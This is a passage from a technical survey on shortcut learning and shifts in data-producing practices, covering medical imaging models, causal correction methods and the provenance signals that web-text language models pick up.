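To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher can change how much of it the representation holds. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this with patients' age. Their networks had a shared part, which produced the representation, and two outputs, one for the disease and one for age. Training normally adjusts the shared part in whatever direction reduces the error in predicting the disease. The researchers added a second adjustment:

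change in the shared part ∝ −(∇L<sub>disease</sub> + s · ∇L<sub>age</sub>)

Each L is the error of one output, and ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest. Training makes age easier to read from the representation when s is positive and harder when s is negative. When s is zero, age has no influence on training. The researchers trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 values of s. For each network, they measured how well a probe could read age and how much the error rates for the disease varied with the patient's age. If error rates vary more with age in the networks that encode age more strongly, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

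They tested this on effusion (fluid around the lungs), using the original X-rays and two altered selections. They also tested a model that recognises acne in photographs of skin. A positive correlation in the table means that stronger encoding of age went with more unequal errors.

| Condition and training data | Difference in average age between people with and without the condition | Correlation |
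|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, gap widened | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, gap removed | about 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

A probe would not have distinguished these cases. Among effusion networks from which it could predict age to within about nine years, error rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when the researchers had removed the age gap and by 47% when they had widened it.

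Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut does not explain why the acne model works less well for older patients. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, since the acne correlation of 0.18 is only slightly smaller than the 0.22 they treat as evidence of a shortcut for effusion. The test worked better for race in a model that detects enlarged hearts, where the correlation was 0.47 and some retrained networks were fairer than the original without being less accurate.

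The same procedure could use the hospital or the scanner in place of age. It requires the training data, a record of the attribute for each patient and enough computing power to train many networks. It would miss a shortcut that harmed every group equally, because it relies on differences in error between groups.

### Editing the image

Changing the input is simpler because it works on a finished model. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* combined this with heat maps. The researchers trained networks as many groups had early in the pandemic, using COVID-19 X-rays from one source and other patients' X-rays from another. One training set paired 408 COVID-19 images, collected from scientific publications and websites, with images from the NIH hospital. The networks could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to predict the disease.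 They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

Heat maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left–right markers, the edges of the image and the shoulders. To check the markers, the researchers swapped them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose about a millionfold for the second. The researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. In another image, moving the shoulders up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, multiplied the odds by about 700. These are individual examples, but they show directly that the network responded to the markers and to the patient's position.

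The researchers also trained a second kind of network to make an X-ray from one group look as if it belonged to the other. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it often added or removed markers too. The method doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular cue beforehand, though someone still has to look at the altered images and understand what changed.

Newer tools can edit an X-ray from a written instruction. RoentMod, built by Cooke and colleagues, adds a disease to a real image and leaves the rest of the patient's anatomy largely unchanged. Two radiologists examined 800 edited images and found 93% of them realistic. Six of the eight diseases appeared as requested in 89–99% of cases, and the researchers dropped the other two.

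They then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and observed how four existing models scored all the other diseases. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 percentiles, enough to move an image from the 20th percentile to the 78th or higher. Even the least affected model, Ark+, gave higher scores for every disease after the researchers added a lung mass.

Some of these increases may be correct responses to an enlarged heart, because RoentMod often enlarged the heart without being asked, in 35–50% of images for most of the diseases. RoentMod was also trained on X-rays from a single Boston hospital. When it adds a disease, it might add traces of how that hospital images very ill patients, and the radiologists might not see them.

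Edited images can also help repair a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on the NIH X-rays and edited versions of them. Its AUROC for fluid in the lungs was 0.901 on new NIH images and 0.796 on images from a Spanish hospital, compared with 0.766 and 0.762 for an existing model trained only on real NIH images. It did slightly worse than the existing model on lung masses in the Spanish images. Because each edited image contained only one added disease, the new model also learned a shortcut that was weaker than the original and worked in the opposite direction, so it tended to underestimate one disease when another was present.

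RoentMod tests whether a model confuses one disease with another, not whether it depends on a hospital's practice. A similar editor could change an X-ray's contrast to match another manufacturer's machine, but someone would first have to suspect that the machine was influencing the model.

### What has to come from outside the model

Probes and the multi-task test need a recorded site, scanner or date for each case, but data curators may have removed that information. The public version of the Boston intensive-care records had shuffled dates, so nobody outside the hospital could have trained a probe to predict the year of care.

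Many changes of practice are not recorded in the data. A claim does not show, for example, that the hospital has started training its doctors to write "anaemia" instead of a blood count. Someone in the billing department knows when that training began, and a researcher can use the date to label each claim as earlier or later and train a probe to distinguish the two groups.

Other methods can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for. The readable pneumonia model revealed one involving chest pain, and a sparse autoencoder revealed one involving diagnoses dated 1 July. UK Biobank had documented its filled-in dates, but the hospitals in the pneumonia study had left no similar note about asthma, so the team had to ask the doctors.

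## Causal tests and corrections

Causal methods use knowledge of how the data arose, such as doctors' knowledge of which pneumonia patients went to intensive care. An analyst writes down what affects what in the hospital or bank that produced the data, then uses this to choose a comparison, a correction or a set of inputs. The data cannot replace this step. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) notes that a model may do arbitrarily badly on future data if nothing is assumed about how those data will differ from the training data.

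*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital, where the inputs have a different distribution. The investigators give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. This makes little difference, though it would help if the hospitals differed only in their mix of patients. The model fails because the second hospital's monitors give different readings for the same patient, so the readings need converting.

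### Before and after a known date

A change of practice with a known date is a natural experiment. Patients admitted the week before usually resemble those admitted the week after, so a sudden difference in their records probably comes from the new practice. Epidemiologists call this design an *interrupted time series*. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini recommend it for changes with a clearly defined starting point, and want researchers to state in advance what kind of effect they expect (*Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, 2016).

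The usual analysis fits one line before the change and another after it:

y<sub>t</sub> = a + b·t + c·A<sub>t</sub> + d·A<sub>t</sub>·(t − t<sub>0</sub>)

Here y<sub>t</sub> could be the percentage of admissions with a sepsis code in month t. A<sub>t</sub> is 0 before the change at t<sub>0</sub> and 1 from then on. a and b are the level and trend before the change, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in trend.

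The trend matters because the share of admissions with a given code may have been rising anyway. Suppose it starts at 4% and rises by 0.1 percentage points a month, and a new billing rule adds 2 points after a year. The average is 4.55% in the first year and 7.75% in the second, so comparing averages would attribute 3.2 points to the rule instead of 2. *RITS* (2021) warns against such comparisons for this reason. Neighbouring months also tend to have similar values, and *The use of segmented regression in analysing interrupted time series studies* (2014) notes that the analysis usually has to allow for this correlation.

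A hospital that kept the old rule can serve as a control. If its codes jumped by 0.5 points in the same month, the estimated effect of the new rule falls from 2 points to 1.5. *Are We in Control?* (2026) explains that researchers commonly trust designs with a control more, because the control shows what happened without the change.

To test a model, a researcher can run it unchanged on patients from before and after the date. In the invented hospital, the average predicted risk would jump from 5% to 8% in the week when the note template appeared. The researcher should also check a negative control, which is something that neither the template nor the billing rule could affect, such as patients' ages or the share of blood cultures that grow bacteria. The refried beans in the knee X-ray study served the same purpose. If the predictions jump while these measures stay level, the model is probably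 responding to the paperwork, but if the measures also jump, the patients may have changed.

Even a clean jump shows only that the model depends on something that changed that week. The researcher could delete the template's line from the new notes and rerun the model to see whether the jump disappears.

Other changes at about the same time can spoil the comparison, as with the two changes that affected kidney codes in 2007. The switch to ICD-10 took place on 1 October, when winter infections are approaching, so an analyst should also look at earlier Octobers. Staff may also start following a new rule before it takes effect, or adopt it slowly, either of which blurs the jump.

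Sometimes a new practice changes which patients are in the data. When a hospital buys its first portable X-ray machine, the images taken before and after the purchase come from different machines and different kinds of patient.

### Adjusting for a recorded regime

When the data include the regime of each case, an analyst can stop the model from using the record to guess it. An ordinary prediction weights each regime by P(r | X), its probability given the record. *Adjustment* replaces this with a fixed weight P(r), usually the regime's share of the training data:

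P<sub>adj</sub>(Y | X) = Σ<sub>r</sub> P(Y | X, r) · P(r)

One way to derive the formula is to give each training case the weight P(r) / P(r | X), so that a case counts for more if its record is unusual for its regime. Among cases with the same record X, the weighted share of regime r is then

P(r | X) · P(r) / P(r | X) = P(r)

This share is the same for every record, so the record no longer indicates the regime. The weights depend only on X and r, so they leave P(Y | X, r) unchanged, and averaging this probability over the new shares gives the formula.

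Statisticians use the same formula to estimate the effect of X on Y when R is their only common cause. Here the disease is also a common cause, and the words in a note do not cause sepsis, so the formula gives a prediction that does not use the trace of the regime, rather than the effect of X on Y. Ding and colleagues used this kind of adjustment on their clinical notes from two sources.

Suppose the invented hospital had introduced its template gradually. Of the 1,000 septic patients each year, 200 have the template in their notes in the first year and 800 in the second. Coders still give the sepsis code to 50% of septic patients in the first year and 80% in the second, whether or not their notes contain the template.

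| Septic patients | First year | Second year | Ordinary prediction | Adjusted prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With template | 100 of 200 coded | 640 of 800 coded | 74% | 65% |
| Without template | 400 of 800 coded | 160 of 200 coded | 56% | 65% |

The ordinary prediction for a patient with the template is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. The adjusted prediction weights the two years equally, so it is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65% whether or not the patient has the template.

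The adjustment requires every kind of record to occur in every regime. In the original version of the example, the template appeared only in the second year, so no data exist for P(Y | X, r) with the template in the first year. Software may still return a number by extrapolating, but two extrapolations that fit the data perfectly can give different adjusted predictions for a patient with the template. Attributing the whole rise in coding to the template gives 80%, while attributing it to the year gives 65%.

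This problem is much worse with whole images. The chest X-ray network could tell Mount Sinai from NIH almost without error, so hardly any image looked as if it could have come from either. Suppose a regime supplied half the data, and one of its images, judged by appearance, had a 1-in-1,000 chance of belonging to it. That image would get a weight of 500, and a few such images would dominate the training. Adjustment is more practical with a short list of recorded variables.

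Adjustment also does not correct the label. All the patients in the table have sepsis, but the adjusted model predicts 65%, the same compromise as a model without the template as an input. An analyst who wants to predict this year's codes can set P(r) to 1 for the current year and get 80%. Estimating the disease from the codes requires outside evidence about which patients go uncoded, such as chart reviews or blood assays, or strong assumptions like those of the hidden Markov correction for unequal testing.

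When a label's definition changes, even the average prediction across the old and new definitions is hard to interpret. Butler and colleagues cite the move from Sepsis-2, which is based on inflammation, to Sepsis-3, which is based on failing organs. A patient with clear inflammation and healthy organs might have a 90% chance of a sepsis label under the old definition and a 10% chance under the new one. If both definitions get equal weight, the adjusted prediction is 50%, which is wrong under either. The developers would have to relabel the old cases by the new definition.

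### Relations that hold in every regime

Another approach uses differences between regimes to choose a model's inputs. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the principle that if a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, their relation to the outcome stays the same when other parts of the system change. A relation that runs through a billing rule or a scanner will often change.

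In their main version, the outcome in regime e is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise:

Y<sup>e</sup> = μ + X<sup>e</sup>γ + ε<sup>e</sup>

The weights γ and the distribution of the noise ε must be the same in every regime, and the noise must be independent of the inputs that have non-zero weights. For every possible set of inputs, the procedure tests whether the fitted weights and the size of the errors agree across regimes. It keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes.

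Suppose the outcome is death, and the candidate inputs are organ failure and the note template. Organ failure becomes more common in the second year, so deaths rise. Neither the template alone nor a model with no inputs can account for the rise, so both fail the test. Organ failure passes with or without the template. It is the only input in both passing sets, so the procedure identifies it as a cause. If the assumptions hold and each test has a 5% error rate, the procedure has at least a 95% chance of identifying no false causes.

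The method may also identify no inputs, because it keeps only those that appear in every passing set. With data from a single regime, there is nothing to compare, so the model with no inputs always passes and no input can appear in every passing set. Two very similar regimes or a small sample have nearly the same effect, because the tests rarely reject any set. Researchers can split one hospital's data by admission date, which comes before the outcome, but this helps only if something relevant changed between the periods. The number of possible sets also grows quickly, from 1,024 with ten inputs to about a trillion with 40.

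The method makes two assumptions that are hard to meet with institutional records. The regime must not directly affect the outcome, and in the main version no hidden variable may affect both the outcome and its causes. A billing rule violates the first assumption whenever the outcome is a diagnosis code. The method is better suited to outcomes such as death, although hospitals can also change treatment.

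Diagnosis also works backward from the signs of a disease to the disease, so a reliable sign can fail the test. For example, a sign might appear in 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones at every hospital. Where 10% of patients are sick, 47% of those with the sign have the disease, and where 40% are sick, 84% do. The relation that the test examines therefore differs between hospitals even though the biology is the same.

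### Selection diagrams

Analysts who know which practices are likely to change can mark them on a graph. In a *selection diagram*, an extra node points to each variable whose mechanism may differ between places or periods. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, illustrate this with a model that diagnoses lung cancer (T) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking (K) raises the risk of cancer and leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the data do not include it:

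K → T → C, K → A → C, S → A

The node S marks the prescribing policy, which varies between hospitals. An ordinary model learns that aspirin suggests smoking and therefore cancer, an association that depends on that policy. Leaving aspirin out does not solve the problem, because aspirin relieves chest pain, so how well pain indicates cancer also depends on how many patients take aspirin. If the model can only drop inputs, it has to drop all of them and predict the overall cancer rate to be safe at every hospital.

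The *surgery estimator* in the same paper keeps more information. It treats aspirin as if someone had assigned it from outside, written do(A), which deletes the arrows into A:

P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) · P(C | T, A)

The model still accounts for aspirin's effect on pain, but no longer uses a prescription as evidence of smoking. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have lung cancer. Among patients on aspirin, 40% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 5% of those without it. For a patient who has chest pain despite taking aspirin, the estimator calculates 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for cancer and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for no cancer, then divides 0.04 by their sum to get a 47% chance of cancer.

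Now suppose that doctors at the training hospital prescribe aspirin to 60% of cancer patients and 30% of the others, because more of the cancer patients smoke. An ordinary model multiplies the two numbers by 0.6 and 0.3 and predicts 64%. That is right at this hospital, but at a hospital that prescribes aspirin without regard to smoking, the right answer is 47% and the model still predicts 64%.

In simulations by Subbaswamy and colleagues, the estimator's error stayed almost constant as the policy changed, while the error of ordinary regression grew quickly. Ordinary regression did better, however, when the policy was close to the one in the training data. The evidence from real data is weaker. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, treating seasons as regimes and guessing the diagram. The estimator had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests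 and the highest in two.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, used the same rental data to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it is restricted to stable inputs. The restricted model had an average error of 58 in seasons outside its training data, against 51 for a model that used every input. But its errors spanned a range of 35, against 105 for the unrestricted model. A hospital that expects only small changes might reasonably prefer the unrestricted model, but one that worries about a rare, large failure might prefer the stable one.

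The 2019 paper also applies its graph to the pneumonia patients with asthma. If the records had included admission to intensive care, a model could have used it, along with pneumonia and asthma, to predict death, and the predictions would have stayed accurate under a new admission policy. But doctors deciding whom to send home need to know the risk without intensive care, and the data include almost no patients with asthma who went without it.

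A diagram can also show that a correction requires data missing from the records. Butler and colleagues describe a hospital that admits people for severe asthma or for heart failure, which are unrelated in the population. Among its patients, those without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, because that is why they were admitted. Asthma therefore looks protective, to a degree that depends on the admission policy. Weighting each patient by 1 / P(admitted | asthma, heart failure) would remove this bias, but estimating that probability requires data on people the hospital did not admit. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject.

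For some diagrams with hidden variables, the stable prediction cannot be calculated from the recorded data, and the surgery algorithm reports failure. It gives no warning when the diagram is wrong. A related method by Subbaswamy and Saria, *Counterfactual Normalization* (2018), subtracts the effect of an unstable cause from a measurement, but it has to assume that effects are linear. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real diagrams are often incomplete, and that shifts in workflow or professional norms may be hard to describe formally.

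### Removing the regime from a representation

An image has no separate input for the scanner that an analyst could delete or adjust, so some researchers try to remove information about the scanner from the learned representation. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, trained a network to recognise HIV infection from brain scans. The 122 patients had an average age of 51 and the 223 healthy people an average of 45, so a network could score well by detecting age.

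The researchers added a second network to predict age from the main network's representation. In each round, the second network improved its predictions, and the main network then changed its representation to make age harder to predict while still supporting the diagnosis. HIV speeds up the ageing of the brain, so removing every sign of age would also have removed some signs of the disease. The researchers therefore trained the age predictor only on healthy people.

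On test groups with matching ages, the new network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people) of 74.2%, compared with 68.4% for an ordinary network. Among younger people with HIV, it detected 62.7% of cases, compared with 36.3% for the ordinary network. When the researchers later tried to predict age from the representation, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.12, down from 0.95.

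*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several such methods. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. The researchers chose the training images so that sex and diagnosis went together in 95% of them, then reversed the pattern in one of the test sets.

Most of the methods divided the representation into one part for the disease and another for sex, and penalised statistical dependence between the two, measured by distance correlation or mutual information. *Rebalancing* instead repeated the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis in the training data until the two were no longer related. The last column shows how often a simple classifier could tell the patient's sex from the disease part, where guessing would give 50%. For the adversarial method, which resembles Zhao and colleagues' approach, the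 classifier used the whole representation.

| Training method | AUROC, original test set | AUROC, reversed test set | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

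Rebalancing alone produced nearly all of the improvement, although sex remained fairly easy to identify. Hiding sex more thoroughly raised AUROC by 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. The extra step seemed to help more on eye scans confounded by artificial noise, where AUROC on the reversed test was 0.90 with rebalancing alone and 0.98 with distance correlation added. Training with mutual information on the chest X-rays took 52 minutes, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

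Rebalancing was possible only because 5% of the images broke the pattern and could be repeated. Zhao and colleagues likewise warn that no method can guarantee to remove a confounder whose values do not overlap between the groups. Both studies also dealt with one known confounder at a time. Müller and Berens caution that a network may switch to another shortcut, as the knee X-ray models did.

### When sicker patients get the portable scanner

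Removing information about a regime from a model makes it less accurate when the regime is related to the illness. If 400 of 1,000 patients X-rayed on a portable machine have pneumonia, and 100 of 1,000 X-rayed on a fixed machine have it, a perfect detector would flag 40% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its output would therefore contain information about the machine.

If a model's representation contains no information about which machine was used, its scores must have the same distribution for both machines. If the model flags 500 patients in total, it has to flag 250 in each group. It then misses at least 150 cases on the portable machine and raises at least 150 false alarms on the fixed one.

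Requiring independence separately among patients with and without pneumonia avoids this problem, because a perfect detector meets that requirement. Zhao and colleagues saw the benefit when they trained networks to distinguish boys' brain scans from girls', with stage of puberty as the confounder. They used a puberty predictor to help remove information about puberty from the networks. On matched groups, accuracy was 83.3% when they trained the predictor on all the children and 88.5% when they trained it only on boys, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary network. Training the predictor only on girls gave 84.3%, probably because few of the girls were at an early stage of puberty.

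The separate requirement still discards useful information about which machine took the X-ray. Suppose an X-ray is so unclear that it looks equally typical of sick and healthy patients. The chance of pneumonia is 40% if it came from the portable machine and 10% if it came from the fixed one, but a model that cannot recognise the machine predicts 25% for both. The 40% and 10% predictions are more precise, but they are right only while the hospital keeps its policy.

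Patients with pneumonia also differ in how ill they are. If the worst cases get the portable machine, training a network to hide which machine was used among pneumonia patients can also lead it to ignore how far the infection has spread. Recorded oxygen levels could help an analyst compare equally ill patients on the two machines, provided that both machines were used on such patients. If every severe case went to the portable machine, no reweighting or retraining could separate the effect of the machine from that of the disease. The Stockholm study of tissue slides avoided this problem by scanning the same slides on five machines, but repeating a chest X-ray on a second machine would expose the patient to more radiation.

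## Models trained on web text

Adjustment and rebalancing work only if someone has recorded which regime each case came from. Web text, the main training material of large language models, rarely comes with that record. A language model learns by predicting each token from the text before it. Anything that reveals who wrote a passage, when they wrote it or how it reached the training set can improve those predictions.

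### Practices that shape web text

Publishers make many word choices in advance, through a style guide or an editorial line. In English-language state media, for example, Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*).

Laws limit what people can publish. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a multilingual language model, cites Russia's 2023 extension of its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda". Russian web pages on the subject are now especially likely to reflect the state's view, because the law suppresses other views. The developers filtered their Russian text by topic for this reason, though they did not measure how the text had changed.

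Moderators decide which posts stay online. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes that Reddit's moderators and administrators introduced new rules in response to AI-written posts soon after ChatGPT's release. Site templates add the same menus and notices to thousands of pages. People who build training sets then extract the text, remove duplicates and very short pages, and often keep only pages that a classifier rates highly.

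Official definitions reach the web through published figures. For example, Heslin and colleagues found that opioid-related hospital stays jumped when American hospitals switched to ICD-10 codes in October 2015. A news article that repeated the new count would have described a surge that came largely from the change in coding. A model trained on the article could not correct for this unless other text explained the switch.

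### News sites block the crawlers

A change in practice can also alter a training set without changing what people write. Training sets depend on *crawlers*, programs that collect web pages, and a site can use a file called robots.txt to ask them to stay away. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites, according to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025). The reputable sites kept adding restrictions between September 2023 and May 2025, while the misinformation sites changed theirs little.

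Publishers opting out of web crawling may have changed the mix of state media in FineWeb, a large public training set. Li and colleagues identified pages from state-owned or state-funded outlets and labelled each outlet as government-controlled or, like the BBC, editorially independent. Controlled outlets supplied about 60% of these English pages from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the jump to opt-outs because the number of independent pages had fallen several-fold, while the number of controlled pages had changed much less. State media made up only 0.19% of all English pages by then, which limits the effect on a model's general knowledge, but the effect could be larger for subjects that few other sites cover.

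In 2025 the database that supplied the labels reclassified the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. All the American pages in the dataset counted as independent before the change, but 58.3% now count as controlled, including articles published years earlier. With labels from 2022, the overall rise is from 33% to 82% instead of from 39% to 93%.

### Machine-written text since 2022

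The largest recent change in how people produce web text is the spread of chatbots. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-text detector on a sample of 5.1 million pages collected between 2019 and August 2026, and corrected the results for the detector's known errors. The share of pages that AI had written or edited rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24%. It was 27.5% on the sites that the rest of the web links to least and 11.6% on the most central ones. It was also higher in English than in other languages, and on .com sites than on .gov or .edu sites.

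In science, the change shows up in the vocabulary. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined 1.2 million papers using 379 words that chatbots favour. Suppose that a share β of papers had help from a language model. The share of papers containing a given word is then

q = (1 − β) · p<sub>human</sub> + β · p<sub>LLM</sub>

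where p<sub>human</sub> and p<sub>LLM</sub> are the word's rates in papers written without and with such help. The researchers estimated p<sub>human</sub> by extending the trend from 2018–2022. They could not observe p<sub>LLM</sub>, but it cannot exceed 1, so

β ≥ (q − p<sub>human</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>human</sub>)

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", whereas the old trend predicted 33%, so at least 0.17/0.67, or 25%, of abstracts must have had help from a chatbot. Searching for any word from a large set gives a much higher minimum, which reached 89% for full papers. This figure includes papers in which a chatbot edited only one paragraph. It also relies on the assumption that people's own vocabulary kept to its trend, but some writers may have picked up words that chatbots use often, and others may avoid them.

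These words indicate roughly when a text was written, but they may now indicate less about where. Before 2023, they were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from countries where most people are. By 2025, they were almost equally common in both.

Researchers disagree about how much of the vocabulary has changed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found a significant change in the use of 9,353 of 71,993 words, or 13%. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) counted just over a thousand affected words and called that negligible beside the tens of millions of distinct words in its data. That comparison is not very informative, since most of those millions must be extremely rare, and a few common words are enough to date a text. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers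 from a computing conference, raises the better objection that a raw change in vocabulary mixes changes in how people write with changes in who is writing. Hospital data have the same problem when a new practice also brings in different patients.

### Signatures of the training set

The filters that developers apply to web pages leave traces too. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell which training set a passage came from, when different teams had built the sets from the same public web archive, Common Crawl. On three similarly filtered sets (C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb), the model was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

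For C4 and FineWeb alone, accuracy was about 87%. Two machine-learning researchers who tried the same task averaged 63%. Mansour and Heckel then altered the passages to find out what the classifier relied on, training a new classifier each time.

| Passages from C4 and FineWeb | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| Reworded sentence by sentence, same layout | 83.2% |
| Reworded freely | 79.5% |
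| Reworded, with little formatting | 66.0% |
| Original words, formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Layout mattered more than wording, but no single change reduced accuracy to the 50% expected from guessing. As with the knee X-rays, other clues remained after one was removed.

Models trained on these sets reproduce the signature in their own text. Mansour and Heckel had three published models, each trained on a different set, generate text from a single starting token. A classifier trained only on the original training sets matched 89.15% of the generated passages to the right set, almost the same as its 89.76% on real passages. These three sets differ more than C4 and FineWeb do, and one of them, FineWeb-Edu, consists of pages selected for educational value, so the classifier could partly rely on subject matter. The experiment shows that a filter affects what a model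 writes without a specific prompt. It did not test the accuracy of the models' answers.

Models can also pick up differences between writers at one publication. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a language model's representations of 2,157 articles from the *Guardian*. In the later layers, the probes identified with 100% accuracy which of 13 authors had written an article. Columnists often return to the same subjects, which probably made this easier.

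### Dates and training order

Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the current year implied by a language model's predictions. They gave the model the words "In 2015 there", varying the year, and compared the probabilities of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with those of present and future ones ("is", "are", "will"). The implied current year is the first for which the past tense is less likely. Across 13 models not yet trained as assistants, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average.

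The researchers also showed that one model uses its representation of a year to predict verb tense. When they replaced the value along a single direction in that representation with the value from another year, the predicted verb changed to match. Telling models that it was a different year had much less effect on their verbs. The models gave the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verbs shifted to match in only 1.7%.

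A model's representations can also reveal the order in which it learned things. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random code, so that the model could not use what it already knew. They split the people into six groups and trained a small version of Llama on one group after another. A probe could tell people in the first group from people in the last with about 90% accuracy, including people the probe had not been trained on. After the model was trained for 30 more rounds on all the groups mixed together, the probe was still right about 63% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

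This result applies less directly to web text than it seems to. The probe did no better than chance when Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed the groups from the start, and developers commonly shuffle their web pages. Repeating an old group at the end made it look like the most recent one, so the signal reflects when the model last saw the data rather than when someone wrote it. The result is most relevant to models that developers later update with newer text. The experiments used artificial data and models with at most 8 billion parameters.

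### No labelled regimes and no single outcome

Hospitals know when they changed their software, but thousands of web publishers change their rules on different days and seldom announce it. The regimes also overlap, since one page can combine a journalist's draft, a chatbot's edits, a house style and a site template, and several training-set filters may then select it. A researcher who wanted to hold out one regime for testing would first have to decide where it begins and ends.

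Doctors could check patient charts to find out whether a sepsis model was wrong, but a language model's training label is the next word in the text. Suppose half the articles about Crimea in a training set come from Russian outlets, which write "rejoined" 95% of the time and "annexed" 5%, and half come from Ukrainian outlets, which do the reverse. A model that cannot recognise the outlet gives each word a probability of 50%, while one that can gives the outlet's usual word 95%. Training penalises a model by −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the actual word, so recognising the outlet cuts the average penalty from 1 to about 0.29. No equivalent of a chart review could show that the second model had taken a shortcut, because it correctly predicts what each outlet writes.

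In this respect a language model is like the insurer that forecasts its own claims, which could legitimately use the billing rule as an input. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to learn about the world. The model has to answer a question about Crimea even if the question contains no clue to any outlet, and if the wording happens to resemble one outlet's prose, the model may give that outlet's answer.

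### The case for knowing the source

Many researchers would regard knowing a text's source as an advantage. People read a joke site and an encyclopedia differently, and they need to know when a text was written to interpret the phrase "the current president". On this view, models need more information about where text comes from.

There is good evidence that labelling texts with their source speeds up training. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's web address in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. On ten standard tests, their model did as well on average as an ordinary one trained on 50% more text. Meaningless codes in place of the addresses worked too, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the addresses help mainly by grouping pages from the same source. *Step 3.5 Flash*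 (2026) describes a large model whose developers also labelled each training text with its source.

The source label also affects a model's answers. Gao and colleagues' model answered 60.9% of common-sense questions correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 54.7% with no address. A model that links reliability to the source can therefore give better answers when a user names a reliable source.

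In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested whether source labels help a model choose between facts that differ by place, such as the month the school year starts. They trained models on the same news articles with and without labels giving each article's web address, country and continent. They asked each question twice, naming a different country each time, and counted how often the model shifted towards the right answer for both. In models with 3 billion parameters, labels raised this rate slightly, from 21.4% to 24.1%, and both models failed on most pairs.

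Including a date in a question can lead a model to use knowledge it would otherwise not use. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, asked four models who held various offices. In 4% to 10% of the cases where a model could produce the newer name, depending on the model, it preferred the older one by default, but a date in the question reversed the preference. Adding a phrase such as "As of 2024" at the start recovered the newer name in 61–81% of these cases.

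A model that relies on a label will also follow a wrong one. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), by Oh, Jwa and colleagues, tested models on two versions of a Wikipedia page, one labelled with the date of the question and the other with the following day. Swapping the two dates, with the text unchanged, lowered accuracy by 38 to 51 percentage points in five open models. Two commercial models accessed through an online interface were much less affected. Training with labels may also make a model worse at handling text without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found, using artificial languages, that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the nature of a text from a short extract.

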